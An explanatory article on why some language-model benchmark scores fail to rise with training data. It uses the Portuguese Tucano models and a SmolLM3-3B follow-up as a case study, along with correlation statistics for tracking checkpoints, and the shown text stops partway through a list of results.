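# Language-model benchmarks that do not improve with more training data: how to diagnose them and what they show about validity

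## Why benchmark scores are expected to rise with training data

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. They judge the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during training and expect the scores to rise, but on some benchmarks the scores stay flat, fluctuate or fall. Knowing how training and scoring work helps to determine whether the problem lies in the model, the measurement or the test.

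### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers measure training data in tokens, usually in billions or trillions. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable.

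The size of the error at one position is the surprisal of the true token, which Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token at one in a thousand costs about ten. Loss is the average over all T tokens of a text:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

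A lower loss is better. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is also the number of bits per token that a program would need to store the text with the model's help, which is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this kind of training as building a compressor (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and some report perplexity, which is *e* raised to that loss. A loss of 2.2 in natural units is a perplexity of about 9, the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens. Tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, so comparing models with different tokenizers fairly requires loss per character or per byte.

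A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Commercial assistants then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and being helpful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during a training run. Running a benchmark on each checkpoint gives a curve of score against training tokens. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

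Loss falls smoothly as the number of tokens grows, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, start from the usual form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate the remaining constants from experiments. Gadre and colleagues used a law of this kind to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

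Within a single training run, N stays fixed and only the last term shrinks. If β were 0.3, each doubling of the tokens would cut that term by about 19 percent, whether from 100 to 200 billion tokens or from one to two trillion. Equal additions of data therefore reduce the term by less and less. This alone may explain why a benchmark curve flattens late in training when plotted on a linear token axis.

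The law also has conditions. It describes well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no law in small models when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. The law also describes finished runs better than unfinished ones, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle lacks the resulting improvement. Du and colleagues saw the same trends in intermediate checkpoints as in finished models, but with more scatter. Finally, the law's constants are specific to one recipe of data and architecture, and loss can change quite differently across successive models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from figures for 13 OpenAI models that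 the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Evaluators therefore use a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved examples before each question so that the most likely continuation is an answer in the same pattern. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a published standard for such tests, specifies five hand-picked examples for each benchmark and balances their correct answer letters to avoid, for example, a set with four As and one B.

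The same question can be asked in several formats. Gu and colleagues illustrate the cloze and letter-choice formats with a school science test question about the main material of the Earth's core. That question can also easily be rewritten to take a free answer.

| Format | What the model receives after the examples | How the program scores it | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | "What is the Earth's core mainly made of? Answer:" | It computes the probability of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations. The item counts as correct if "iron" ranks highest. | About 25% |
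| Letter-choice | The same question, then "A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz. Answer:" | It compares the probabilities of the letters. The item counts as correct if B ranks highest. | 25% |
| Free-answer | The same text as in the cloze format | The model writes an answer, and the program extracts it and checks it against "iron". | About 0% |

In the cloze format, long answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, which would favor short options whatever the question. One correction divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by its number of characters. Another divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question. Gu and colleagues prescribe the second for benchmarks whose options contain unusual wording. Neither correction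 helps with an option such as "none of the above", whose probability as a piece of text has little to do with whether it is right.

The letter-choice format, which resembles a human exam, requires the model to match each option with its label. Models tend to learn this skill later in training than the knowledge being tested. In the free-answer format, the model has no list of options to narrow its guesses, and its score depends partly on the program that extracts the answer, which may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

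These choices change scores substantially. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7 percent for Meta's Llama3-70B in the letter-choice format and 69.0 percent in the cloze format. They also found two published "25-shot ARC-Challenge" scores for the smaller Llama3-8B, 78.6 and 60.2 percent, which differed because one source used letters and the other cloze. They recommend running both formats and reporting the better result, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does for the OLMo 2 family of open models. This works well for comparing finished models but is riskier for a curve over checkpoints, which can switch formats partway. A bend at the switch would be weak evidence about learning, so a study of trends should plot each format separately.

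The last column of the table gives the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. A model at 25 percent on a four-option test has shown no knowledge, so it makes sense to measure from there. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescale accuracy Q as

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

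which turns 40 percent on a four-option test into 20 percent of the distance between guessing and perfection. They do not simply assume one in four. A barely trained model can have a bias towards certain options, so they train ten very small models and use the average score as the chance level.

The highest attainable score is also uncertain. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which prevent even an excellent model from reaching 100 percent. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the attainable maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them.

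### The expectation and the evidence for it

Benchmark scores are expected to rise with training data on the assumption that more training tokens make a model more capable and that the benchmark measures part of that capability. The second part of this assumption is a claim about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Validity depends on the model being tested as well as on the questions. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the fifteen models that Gu and colleagues tested scored near chance when choosing an answer letter but above chance on the same questions in the cloze format. For those eight, the letter-choice score was a poor measure of science knowledge.

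Several experiments support the expectation. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested their checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss and score, where −1 means that the score rises every time the loss falls, was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and −0.804 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models scored at chance level on MMLU early in training. Models of different sizes had about equal scores at equal loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, whose scores follow a single monotonic curve on every task it includes.

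Krajewski and colleagues skip loss altogether and model accuracy directly from parameters and tokens:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This formula fit well across twelve benchmarks, predicting accuracy to within 1.8 percentage points on average for training runs held out from the fitting. But with positive constants, the formula can only rise as D grows, so its success is evidence about those twelve popular benchmarks and can't be used to identify one that behaves differently.

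Task selection matters even more in Gadre and colleagues' work. They predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error to within one percentage point, but only across 17 of 46 tasks, which they chose because a small model already scored at least ten points above chance on them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. The other 28 include tasks on which scores fell, reversed direction or showed no trend.

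Some of the 28 benchmarks that make up the 61 percent do improve, but noisily or suddenly, so they do not fit the simple curve that the three researchers were testing. Some other trends were missing because the models compared were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models with similar losses but did show one in a collection with a wider spread. The expectation that scores rise with training data is therefore well founded for an average over tasks that already give a signal, but much weaker for any one benchmark. Many of the fourteen benchmarks tracked in 2024 during the training of Tucano, a family of Portuguese language models, showed little or no rise.

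### Why the link is indirect

Training improves a model's prediction of text without using its benchmark score. Du and colleagues identify two gaps between pretraining loss and benchmark performance. First, the loss is an average over every token in every document, while performance on a benchmark item depends on the probability of one answer after one question. The average can fall because the model gets better at predicting program code or recipes, without getting better at the benchmark's questions. Second, if the training data contains nothing like the question, the model has to generalize, and how well it does so depends on model size and other factors besides training loss.

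Accuracy adds a third gap because it depends on how the probability of the correct answer compares with those of the other options. Suppose that in the cloze format an early checkpoint gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 2 percent and "magma" 3 percent, and a later checkpoint gives them 8 and 9 percent. The surprisal of "iron" has dropped from 5.6 to 3.6 bits, a large improvement, but the item still scores zero. If "iron" then rose from 8 to 10 percent while "magma" stayed at 9, surprisal would drop by only another 0.3 bits, but the item would score one.

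Many forecasting methods ignore these gaps. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), one common family of methods assumes that average loss is enough to predict every benchmark score, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve from chance to a plateau. The paper's own method uses the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same, even if their sizes or architectures differ. The data then determines a curve for each task, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. The curve need not be predictable or always rise, so as training on more tokens moves the model along it, scores on some tasks may stay flat or fall.

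Scores can also rise without a drop in pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A series of checkpoints from one base model therefore gives the clearest test of whether training tokens affect scores.

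A flat or erratic curve therefore has several possible explanations, and it is sensible to check them roughly in order of effort, easiest first. The score may be so noisy that it hides a real rise. The benchmark may be so hard that the model stays at chance, or so easy that the score has no room to rise. The score may actually decline as training continues. The token count may be a poor measure of training, for instance because the training data included material resembling the test. Or the test may not measure the ability it is named for.

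## Fourteen Portuguese benchmarks tracked during training

Several of these explanations can apply within a single set of benchmarks. One example comes from Tucano, a set of four models that researchers at the University of Bonn trained from scratch on Portuguese text. *Tucano* (Corrêa, Sen et al., 2024) reports that scores on four of its fourteen benchmarks rose clearly with the number of training tokens in every model, while scores on the other ten did not. In 2026, the group retested nine of those ten with a model trained on over twenty times as many tokens as the largest Tucano model. Some turned out to have been too hard for the Tucano models, while others still showed little or no trend.

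### The models and the benchmarks

Corrêa and colleagues assembled GigaVerbo, a collection of about 200 billion tokens from Portuguese web pages, blog posts, legal documents and encyclopedia articles. They trained a small program to recognize poor text and used it to remove about 30 percent of the documents, which left 129 billion tokens. That is little for a modern language model, so they repeated text, citing an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text reduce loss almost as well as new text. The three smaller models trained on a mixture in which some of the better sources appear up to four times. The largest model went through the whole filtered collection four times, so its token count overstates how much different text it saw.

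The models have about 160 million, 630 million, 1.1 billion and 2.4 billion parameters, and they trained on 169, 211, 250 and 515 billion tokens, respectively. Even the largest received 210 tokens per parameter, about ten times the 20 or so that, by a common rule of thumb, give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Loss fell as expected, and the larger models reached lower values, so the models were getting better at predicting Portuguese regardless of their benchmark scores.

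The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 10.5 billion tokens, which gave roughly 16 checkpoints for the smallest model and 49 for the largest, and ran all fourteen benchmarks on each one. Ten of the benchmarks were originally written in Portuguese, and four are machine translations from English. Nine of the ten originals come from an existing Portuguese test suite that uses only the free-answer format, with 3 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. Several of these nine started out as datasets for older models that are trained separately for each task. Corrêa and colleagues question how well such datasets work for models that see only a few examples.

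The remaining five benchmarks use three formats. On CALAME-PT and LAMBADA, the model sees no solved examples and must produce the exact last word of a passage. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag use the cloze format with a correction for answer length. On TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer, and a second program estimates how close its meaning is to that of reference answers.

### Correlations between score and tokens

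For each benchmark and each model, Corrêa and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between score and number of training tokens across checkpoints. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. They treated values above 0.6 as a clear positive trend.

| Benchmark | Task | 160M | 630M | 1.1B | 2.4B |
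|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALAME-PT | Last word of a passage | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ASSIN2 RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| ASSIN2 STS | Similarity of two sentences | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.81 | −0.50 |
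| HateBR | Offensive comments | −0.56 | 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | −0.16 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| TweetSentBR | Sentiment of tweets | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| PT Hate Speech | Hate speech | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| ENEM | National secondary-school exam | 0.10 | −0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| BLUEX | University entrance exams | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
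| OAB | Brazilian bar exam | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| FAQUAD NLI | Whether one text supports another | −0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

CALAME-PT, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and ARC-Challenge are the only benchmarks with correlations above 0.6 at every model size. A high correlation means that scores rose consistently, but the rise can be very small. ARC-Challenge barely qualifies, and its scores rose very little. The finished models scored between 27.0 and 30.4 percent on it, where guessing would earn about 25. On HellaSwag, which has the same chance level, they scored between 33.1 and 47.2 percent.

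Many of the other correlations are far from zero, although the paper's abstract reports "little to no correlation". On the sentence-similarity test ASSIN2 STS, the correlation is 0.81 for the model with 1.1 billion parameters and −0.50 for the one with 2.4 billion. On HateBR, it is −0.56 for the smallest model, 0.65 for the second smallest and −0.36 for the largest. The correlations for ASSIN2 RTE and TruthfulQA also exceed 0.6 at one model size and are negative at another. Such large values in both directions would be surprising if the tests had just been too hard for the models.

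A change in how a model answers could produce these swings. HateBR is scored with macro F1, which averages a separate score for each class. On a test with two classes of equal size, random guessing scores about 50 percent, and giving the same label every time scores 33. A model that drifts towards one label therefore falls below chance even if it has lost no ability. Corrêa and colleagues found that further training made their largest model score worse than random guessing on HateBR, but they do not report which labels it gave.

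Scores on the bar exam, OAB, correlate weakly but positively with training tokens in all four models. Corrêa and colleagues call the exam "entirely uncorrelated" with tokens, but a slow improvement under heavy noise would also produce similar correlations. FAQUAD NLI is closest to flat, with a correlation of 0.00 in both middle-sized models. With so few checkpoints, none of the weaker correlations is strong evidence on its own.

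### How the researchers explained the missing trends

Corrêa and colleagues first suspected that the models were too small, and that scores on ENEM, BLUEX and OAB might rise above chance only in models with more than perhaps 7 billion parameters. They set this idea aside because ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are also multiple-choice, and scores on those rose even in the smallest model. They also pointed out that OAB scores showed no trend even though the training data included over 4 billion tokens of legal text.

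The comparison with ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag is weaker than it looks because the exams use the free-answer format instead of cloze. Gu and colleagues showed that the format alone can determine whether a weak model scores above chance. A bar exam is also much harder than school science.

All four benchmarks with a consistent trend are close to what pretraining teaches. CALAME-PT and LAMBADA test next-word prediction, and HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge compare the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made texts. On the nine tests from the Portuguese suite, a model must also work out from the examples what sort of answer to write. This difference in format could explain much of the split, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test the same questions in two formats, so their data can't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty.

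Meta's Llama-2-7b and two Portuguese models based on Llama clearly outperformed the rest on ENEM, BLUEX, OAB and FAQUAD NLI, four tests where Tucano showed no trend. Corrêa and colleagues suspected that good scores on such tests reflect luck or "overfitting to the style of evaluation", for instance through training on exam-like questions. They had no access to these models' training data and presented the idea as a hypothesis. The obvious alternative explanation is model size, since all three models have 7 billion parameters, the size at which the researchers had first thought exam scores might improve.

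The researchers concluded that the results "question the validity of these evaluations". They recommended the four benchmarks with a consistent trend as the most reliable indicators for Portuguese models trained on ordinary web text, and used only those four for their main comparison with other models. That choice is sensible for following a training run, but it could bias a ranking of models, because the researchers chose the tests by looking at their own models' progress and left out several on which the Llama-based models were stronger.

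Retests have reproduced the published scores on the four recommended benchmarks fairly closely. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B*, retested all four Tucano models on CALAME-PT and came within one point of the original figures. For the model with 1.1 billion parameters, their scores were within 1.5 points of the originals on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and 3.2 points lower on LAMBADA, where they used a different scoring method. Such checks are useful because faults in a test setup can change scores substantially. An error in converting the tokenizer of their own model, Manacá-1B, had cut its LAMBADA score from 45.3 to 25.0 percent. But they tested only finished Tucano models, so their work does not confirm the correlations.

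Token counts are also of little use for comparing models from different training runs. Manacá-1B has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on about 42 billion tokens, yet it beat the largest Tucano on LAMBADA by a wide margin.

### What changed in the journal version

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the study in the journal *Patterns* in July 2025. They kept every correlation but changed the interpretation. They removed the sentence questioning the benchmarks' validity and no longer mention the benchmark finding in the abstract. They now suggest that the tests without a consistent trend may require specialized knowledge that GigaVerbo lacks, and that synthetic training text could supply it. They add that these tests may still be useful. They still suspect overfitting and chance, and still call for better Portuguese benchmarks.

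The two versions imply different remedies. If a test is invalid, a developer should replace it, but if the training data lacks the necessary knowledge, the developer should keep the test and improve the data. Corrêa and colleagues ran no new experiment to decide between the two explanations. Missing knowledge could plausibly explain the results on the school and university exams. It fits the bar exam less well, because the training data contains billions of tokens of legal text, and judging the sentiment of a tweet does not seem to require specialized knowledge. The project's web page for *Tucano* still has the 2024 abstract and the original suspicion about overfitting.

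### The same benchmarks on a longer training run

Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, re-evaluated the nine benchmarks from the Portuguese suite using checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Hugging Face trained the model on 11.5 trillion tokens in several languages, with Portuguese making up a small part. For each benchmark, they looked for the first checkpoint that scored at least five points above chance. They also computed the Spearman correlation, a rank correlation, between score and training steps. A value of 1 means that every checkpoint scored higher than the one before.

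| Benchmark | Chance level (%) | Tokens at first score 5 points above chance (billions) | Score at that checkpoint (%) | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | 20.0 | 755 | 25.1 | 0.88 |
| BLUEX | 22.5 | 755 | 27.7 | 0.86 |
| OAB | 25.0 | 1,038 | 30.7 | 0.81 |
| ASSIN2 STS | 0.0 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.79 |
| ASSIN2 RTE | 50.0 | 188 | 71.1 | 0.61 |
| HateBR | 50.0 | 94 | 58.8 | 0.29 |
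| PT Hate Speech | 47.9 | 94 | 55.6 | 0.21 |
| FAQUAD NLI | 45.6 | 94 | 53.7 | 0.03 |
| TweetSentBR | 32.8 | 188 | 49.2 | −0.08 |

SmolLM3-3B needed at least 755 billion tokens to get clearly above chance on the three exams, while the longest Tucano run stopped at 515 billion. SmolLM3-3B's exam scores rose quite consistently over its whole run, so Tucano's scores most likely showed no trend because the exams were still too hard for it. The exact token counts are less reliable, because the checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart and ENEM passed its 25 percent threshold with a score of only 25.05. A few different answers could have moved the crossing to another checkpoint.

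Results for other models suggest that a model can do better than guessing on the exams with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base has 0.6 billion parameters, but the company trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. On five hard tests, including the three exams, it averaged 32 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 2 percent for the Tucano model with 2.4 billion parameters. The larger number of tokens may not fully explain the difference, because Qwen3's training data may also have contained more exam-like material.

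A new Tucano model with 0.6 billion parameters gives some evidence on that point. Its developers deliberately included many synthetic multiple-choice questions in its 408 billion training tokens, because earlier work had found that practice with the format can raise scores. The model still got only 1 percent of the way on the same five tests, so familiarity with the format was evidently not enough at that model size and amount of training data.

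SmolLM3-3B was already well above chance on HateBR, PT Hate Speech, FAQUAD NLI and TweetSentBR after 94 or 188 billion tokens, so excessive difficulty cannot explain the results on these benchmarks. More than 11 trillion further tokens brought little or no consistent improvement. The lack of improvement in the Tucano table therefore had at least two causes, and a longer run would have helped with the exams but not with these four benchmarks.

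These four benchmarks differ in how much their scores fluctuated. PT Hate Speech scores changed by an average of 11 points from one checkpoint to the next, and HateBR scores by 9, which is enough to hide a modest rise. FAQUAD NLI scores stayed flat and were among the steadiest of the nine. Corrêa and colleagues also describe that benchmark as extremely volatile, but their own figures show an average change of only 2.5 points.

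### The effect of changing the format

Corrêa and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the free-answer format, which they say often requires over a trillion tokens before scores improve meaningfully. Their results only partly support this. SmolLM3-3B was clearly above chance by 188 billion tokens on five of the eight free-answer tests for which they report when it passed that level. On MMLU, which they ran in the letter-choice format, it needed 755 billion, the same as on ENEM. Question difficulty seems to matter at least as much as format.

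They also converted the ASSIN2 entailment task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, to the letter-choice format, with 5 solved examples instead of 15. The average change in score between checkpoints fell from 12.7 points to 3.5, but the Spearman correlation also fell, from 0.61 to 0.18, so the steadier version was worse at tracking training. The change of format may have removed the trend, but the number of examples changed as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

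### Limits of the comparison

The SmolLM3-3B follow-up differs from the Tucano study in several ways, so its results do not directly show how Tucano would have done with more data. SmolLM3-3B is larger than any Tucano model and was trained on a different mixture of text. Its first 755 billion tokens probably contained far less Portuguese than the largest Tucano model's 515 billion, and some of its exam skills may have come from English text. Results from a single model also cannot show whether a trend changes direction with model size, as it did on HateBR and ASSIN2 STS. The follow-up also did not include TruthfulQA.

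The change of statistic also affects the comparison. A score that rises steeply at first and then very slowly can have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a much lower Pearson correlation. The increase on ENEM from 0.48 in the largest Tucano to 0.88 in SmolLM3-3B therefore does not measure how much better the test worked.

The results also depend on which part of training the checkpoints cover. Tucano's begin at about 10 billion tokens and SmolLM3-3B's at about 94 billion. CALAME-PT and LAMBADA, which had some of the strongest trends in Tucano, reached Spearman correlations of only 0.62 and 0.58 in SmolLM3-3B, well below those of the exams, possibly because the model made most of its progress on predicting last words before or soon after the first checkpoint. A benchmark can thus be informative early in training and much less so later, while an exam such as ENEM can be more informative later.

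Other researchers could resolve some of this uncertainty without training new models, because the Bonn group has published Tucano's checkpoints and evaluation logs. They could compute Spearman correlations for the original runs and rerun ENEM and OAB on the same checkpoints in the cloze format. If scores rose in the cloze format but stayed flat in the free-answer format, the format would be the likely obstacle. If scores stayed at chance in both, the questions were probably too hard for the models.

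## Measuring whether a score rises with tokens

The Tucano table lists correlations without margins of error, which makes it hard to tell a slow rise from an accident. It also omits how many points each score gained. A developer who wants a more informative answer can follow five steps:

1. Use the same questions, solved examples, answer format and scoring program for every checkpoint.
2. Take checkpoints from a single training run at even intervals of tokens.
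3. Plot the score against tokens, and again against the logarithm of tokens.
4. Compute a correlation, with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
5. Report how many points the score gained.

Keeping the test identical is hard. Lourie and colleagues looked at ten tasks that two research groups had run with different testing software. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily as loss fell in one group's models but went up and down in the other's, where the software also offered fewer answer choices. The models differed too, so the software may not explain the whole discrepancy. For Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations, one of the two programs had a wrong answer key until a later version corrected it. A developer who updated that program halfway through a training run could have seen a jump in the curve unrelated to learning.

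Evenly spaced checkpoints keep any one stretch of training from getting extra weight. Plotting the score on a logarithmic token axis as well as a linear one helps because even steady learning flattens on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the tokens has the same width, so a real halt is easier to see. Plots also show patterns that a correlation misses. For example, a score that rises from 30 to 50 and then falls symmetrically back to 30 has zero correlation with tokens.

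### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose there are n checkpoints, and checkpoint i has seen x_i tokens and scores y_i. The Pearson correlation, which Corrêa and colleagues used for Tucano, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The Spearman correlation replaces tokens and scores with their ranks. If d_i is the difference between a checkpoint's rank by tokens and its rank by score, and no two scores are equal, then

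$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When scores tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the Pearson formula applied to the ranks gives ρ. The Kendall correlation compares every pair of checkpoints. With C for the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher and D for the number in which it scores lower,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

All three range from −1 to 1. The following made-up series has six checkpoints:

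| Tokens (billions) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 26 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 41 |
| Rank of score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With tokens in units of 100 billion, the numerator of the Pearson formula is 46 and the denominator is the square root of 17.5 × 150, or 51.2, so r is 0.90. Only the third and fourth checkpoints are out of order, each by one rank, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The score rises in 14 of the 15 pairs of checkpoints and falls in one, so Kendall's τ is 13/15, or 0.87.

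Pearson's r measures how closely points fit a straight line, so it is lower for the flattening curve that scaling laws predict. For this series, r rises to 0.97 when computed against the logarithm of tokens, while ρ and τ stay the same because a logarithm does not change the order of the checkpoints. Pearson's r is also sensitive to a single extreme score.

The rank correlations depend only on the order of the scores. They would be the same if the fourth score were 35 instead of 37, although the drop would be three times as large. Late in training, when the true score hardly changes, the order of neighboring checkpoints is mostly noise, which lowers ρ and τ even if the score rose a lot earlier. Kendall's τ is the easiest to explain, since 0.87 is the share of rising pairs (93 percent) minus the share of falling pairs (7 percent). It is usually smaller than ρ on the same data, so a threshold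 chosen for one does not suit the other.

### How uncertain a correlation is

The usual interval for a Pearson correlation relies on the Fisher transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose errors follow roughly a bell curve:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting the two results back gives a 95 percent interval for r.

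The smallest Tucano model had about 16 checkpoints, and its scores on OAB, the Brazilian bar exam, had a correlation of 0.34 with tokens. That gives a z of 0.354 with a standard error of 0.277, so the 95% confidence interval is −0.190 to 0.898 for z and −0.19 to 0.72 for r. The data are compatible with a slight decline, no trend or a fairly strong rise.

With 16 checkpoints, r has to reach about 0.50 for the interval to exclude zero, but with 49, as in the largest Tucano model, it only has to reach 0.28. Reaching a fixed cut-off such as Tucano's 0.6 is therefore much stronger evidence in a run with many checkpoints than in one with few.

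Combining models can help detect a trend. Averaging OAB's z values from all four Tucano models, weighted by n − 3, gives a combined correlation of 0.26 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.43, which would favor a slow rise over no trend. Looking at many benchmarks makes it harder to tell a real trend from luck. The Tucano table contains 56 correlations, so about three would appear to differ from zero even if no benchmark had a trend.

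These calculations assume that the checkpoints are independent, but checkpoints from the same run are not. Each is the previous model after a limited number of further adjustments, so it gets many of the same questions right and wrong. If a model drifts towards answering "yes" for a while, several neighboring scores shift together, and a long drift looks like a trend. A rough correction replaces n with n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), where φ is the correlation between neighboring checkpoints' departures from the trend line. If φ were 0.5, the 16 checkpoints would be worth about 5.3 independent ones, the OAB interval would stretch from −0.73 to 0.93, and the combined interval for the four models would include zero again. Anyone could estimate φ from Tucano's published evaluation logs instead of assuming it.

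Smoothing the curve first makes this problem worse. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averages scores over five neighboring checkpoints and drops the first tenth of each run before fitting a curve. That is reasonable for prediction, but adjacent averages share four of their five checkpoints, so a correlation computed from them will look much more certain than it is.

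A falling learning rate is a separate problem because it can raise scores by itself. While the rate is high, each adjustment tends to overshoot, so the parameters jitter around a good setting and settle only as the rate falls. Corrêa and colleagues lowered the rate smoothly over 90 percent of each Tucano run, down to a tenth of its maximum, and then held it constant. The rate therefore fell almost in step with the rising token count, and the correlations cannot separate the effect of more text from that of smaller adjustments.

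One remedy is to keep the learning rate constant for the whole stretch under study. Another is to copy each checkpoint and train the copy briefly while lowering the rate, so that every point on the curve comes from a finished model. This requires extra training, but copying a few checkpoints may be enough. Bhagia and colleagues had to do something similar with a model that stopped 3.9 trillion tokens into a 5-trillion-token schedule. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to its planned final value, which made it comparable with their smaller, finished models.

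### The size of the gain

None of the three coefficients depends on how far a score moved. A series of 30.0, 30.1, 30.2, 30.3, 30.4 and 30.5 percent has a correlation of exactly 1 by all three formulas, even though each step is only one more correct answer on a test with 1,000 questions. The earlier series gained 15 points and would be far more useful for following a training run, but its correlations are lower.

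The simplest supplement is the difference between the first and last scores, preferably averaged over a few checkpoints at each end. The gain per doubling of tokens is better for comparing runs of different lengths. It is the slope of a line fitted to the score against the base-2 logarithm of tokens. For the series in the table, it is about 5.6 points. If a run covers only one or two doublings, scores on even a good benchmark may not rise much.

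### What other training runs show

The software company ServiceNow tracked twelve benchmarks for *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025). Its researchers started from an existing model with 12 billion parameters, duplicated some of its layers to reach 15 billion, and trained the result on another 100 billion tokens. Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, they saw three patterns:

- **Large gains.** GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 75 to 85 percent. HumanEval, a programming test, went from 30 to 42 with large swings on the way. MMLU went from 68 to 72, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 52 to 56.
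- **Moderate, steady gains.** ARC-Challenge rose from 64 to 66 percent, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, from 27.5 to 32. ARC-Easy, MMLU Pro and MUSR also belong to this group.
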